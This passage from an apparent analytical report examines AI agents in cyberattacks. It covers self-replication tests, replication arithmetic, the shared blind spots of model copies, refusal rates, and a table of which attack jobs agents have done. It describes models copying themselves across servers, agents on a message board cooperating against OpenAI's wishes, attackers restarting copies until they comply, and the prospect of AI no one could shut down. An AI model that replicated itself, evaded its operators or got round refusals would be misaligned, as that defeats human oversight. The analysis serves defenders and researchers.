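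The servers were easy targets. Each had one deliberate flaw and no defensive software, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly". He also thinks defenders would notice an intruder sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy.

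Whether one agent or many copies could fill every role depends on whether anyone is watching. Air and colleagues note that companies with suitable processors often move large models around, and that making a copy took only 30 to 60 minutes. They think the main obstacle is probably finding suitable servers, which need both powerful processors and a flaw the model can exploit.

Palisade's online simulator shows how much depends on the supply of targets. With unlimited targets, Opus made 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. A simple calculation gives almost the same number. If every copy attacks one new machine every 45 minutes and succeeds 81 per cent of the time, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 in each round:

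1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,300.

If only one machine in a hundred is suitable, the factor falls to 1.0081, and there are on average 1.14 copies after 12 hours. Palisade calls its own figure an upper limit.

Smaller models would run on more machines. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a university prototype of a virus that runs its AI model on the processors of the machines it infects. In October, Anthropic researchers warned that small models might soon spread across insecure household devices, although current systems were unreliable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026). An attacker who relies on stolen machines may therefore have to choose between many weak copies and a few strong ones. Renting or stealing access to a commercial model avoids that choice but leaves the campaign dependent on the AI company.

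### The reasons for splitting work, applied to copies

Copies of one agent all start with the same skills, so dividing work among them saves no time on learning those skills. They still have to learn about each victim, but one copy can pass its notes to the next. Some specialization may return because a smaller model trained for one job can cost less to run than a large model that can do everything.

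Copies of an agent are limited by computing power rather than working hours. A hundred copies could divide the 50,000 emails in a mailbox the GRU stole and finish quickly, if someone paid for the computing. A person who had to check every email the copies marked as important could still slow them down.

Copies of one agent can keep a campaign's secrets by working in separate contexts. A copy that manages servers doesn't need the victim's name, and if it never receives the name, its records can't reveal it. But the separation fails if all the records are in one place, as they were on BOSSAI's exposed server, or if one AI company sees every copy's requests. The person who runs all the copies can also still go to prison, and knows more about the campaign than most members of a large gang would.

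Identity and reputation are still scarce. Copies can share a trusted account and answer customers at any hour, which no single broker could do. But they also share the account's reputation, so one bad deal can damage it for all of them. Copying a model also doesn't create another passport or another person who can collect cash.

### One flaw in every copy

An agent that stops is easy to replace, because a copy with the same skills can continue from its notes. By contrast, Conti couldn't quickly replace Stern, and LockBit attracted mostly beginners after the police raid. But the copy also has the same weaknesses as the agent it replaces.

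Suppose the pump maker's network contains a decoy server. Every copy mistakes 5 per cent of such decoys for real servers, because the model has a blind spot. With the rest, each copy has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If *s* is the share of decoys in the blind spot and *e* the chance of error outside it, the chance that all *n* copies are wrong is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *e*ⁿ.

One copy is wrong 24 per cent of the time. Three copies are all wrong just under 6 per cent of the time, and with a thousand copies the figure is still at least 5 per cent.

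Refusals in the Palisade tests suggest that copies share such tendencies. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs against the first server, in none of 114 runs against the second, and in 78 per cent of 421 runs at the third stage. An attacker could therefore lose most of the copies in one situation and none in another, although the wording of the instructions also varied. At the third stage 94 runs still went ahead, and an attacker who can restart a copy doesn't need all of them to comply.

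The agents on OpenAI's message board shared a damaging false belief that a scorer would reject the flags they had calculated. Wijk and colleagues report that agents that had seen such a flag called themselves "poisoned", and that some warned newcomers not to look at theirs. The mistake may have spread through these messages, or many copies may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same paper about the test. Either way, the hundreds of agents did not correct it.

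Recognizable habits are another shared weakness. Suspected North Korean hackers used AI to make photos of fake recruiters, and Google found a hidden watermark in the photos that confirmed their origin. Once defenders can recognize such a mark, they can search for it everywhere. Copies don't always behave alike, though. In the Palisade tests, they transferred the model in several ways and arranged its files differently, so a defender who had studied one copy might miss the next.

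Inside cryptocurrency companies, these hackers exploited the sameness of AI tools by changing a settings file so that starting Claude Code would download a backdoor. A criminal group whose agents all load the same settings would be just as exposed to a rival who changed them.

A group can use several models to avoid shared errors. If two models had unrelated blind spots of the size in the decoy example, three copies of each would all be wrong only about once in 300 cases. Attackers already mix models, as the makers of exploit_agent and BOSSAI did. But models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. On the message board, agents running on two OpenAI models joined the attack on Hugging Face. A mixed team may also include weaker models, since three of the five models in Hacktron's PHP test failed.

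An experienced human operator might recognize a decoy that every model misses. But people also need wages and holidays, get into arguments, and might talk to the police. A group would probably keep them for the few decisions where a mistake shared by all the models would do the most damage.

### Firms without employees

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies made entirely of AI workers. Unlike a human firm, such a company could copy its best engineer or a whole team that works well together. Copies of the chief executive could replace the middle managers, and a central model could learn from everything the copies did. Patel expects almost no misunderstandings and no employees pursuing their own interests. He also expects these firms to become much larger, based on Coase's argument that firms grow when internal coordination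 becomes cheaper.

He is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how they would work. He also assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can, which takes for granted a reliability that hacking agents have yet to demonstrate. In his account, such firms would still need profits and losses from the outside world to show whether their plans worked, and their owners might understand very little of what the AI managers were doing.

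The copies on the message board had little trouble cooperating with one another, but they did so against the wishes of OpenAI, which ran them. This gives the owners a reason to worry, because the copies' shared aim is an advantage only if the owners have the same aim.

Others expect people to keep some jobs for longer. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Management becomes automated over the following years, but many companies keep a human board and employ people for tasks that suit them. The scenario distinguishes doing the work from deciding its purpose, though it isn't evidence that companies will develop this way.

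AI companies are a useful comparison because they have the strongest models and can use them legally. According to AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, the companies' agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The companies may keep people in these jobs for safety as well as for their judgment, so this doesn't prove that agents couldn't do the work.

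People also disagree about how soon agents could survive without an owner. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the world was quickly approaching the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". O'Reilly thinks the experiment was valuable but points out that malware has copied itself for decades. They could both be right, since Ladish is mainly describing where the trend leads, while O'Reilly is describing how today's models would fare against a company with ordinary monitoring.

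### How far agents have got in each job

In the table, "done by agents" means agents did most of the job in a real attack without a person approving each step. "With human help" means people supplied plans, materials or important decisions. "Not shown" means the public evidence contains no clear case, although one may exist. The ratings reflect the best documented cases, so they don't mean a typical agent could do the job.

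| Job | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | With human help | BOSSAI's agents found 489 targets at Thai universities, but a person chose the campaign |
| Exploits for published flaws | Done by agents | The PaperCut attacker's agents developed and used them against at least 395 organizations |
| Exploits for unknown flaws | With human help | A model probably found the flaw behind the criminal zero-day of May 2026; people planned the attack |
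| Writing and disguising malware | With human help | MUDDYCOAST's members used Gemini to write their own malware |
| Gaining entry | Done by agents | The Cairn hacker's agents broke into over 100 sites after a short instruction |
| Selling access | Not shown | No known sale in which an agent won the buyer's trust |
| Working inside a network for hours or days | With human help | Vapor Panda's operator gave orders and supplied old stolen files |
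| Staying hidden for months | Not shown | GTG-1002 apparently passed access to other teams for longer operations |
| Managing infrastructure | With human help | Gemini moved a small botnet, but its owner had to shut down the old server |
| Sorting stolen data | With human help | Claude ranked a victim's databases, and the operator decided what to take |
| Negotiating a ransom | Not shown | No documented negotiation run by an agent |
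| Moving stolen cryptocurrency | Not shown | The Binance launderers appear to have used ordinary automation |
| Turning it into cash | Not shown | Brokers and account holders still do this |
| Dividing work among agents | Done by agents | Coordinators emerged during the attack on Hugging Face |
| Setting the purpose, hiring and paying people | Not shown | People set the goals in the documented criminal and state campaigns |
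| Work at the victim's location | Not shown | GRU officers had to travel to reach hotel Wi-Fi networks |
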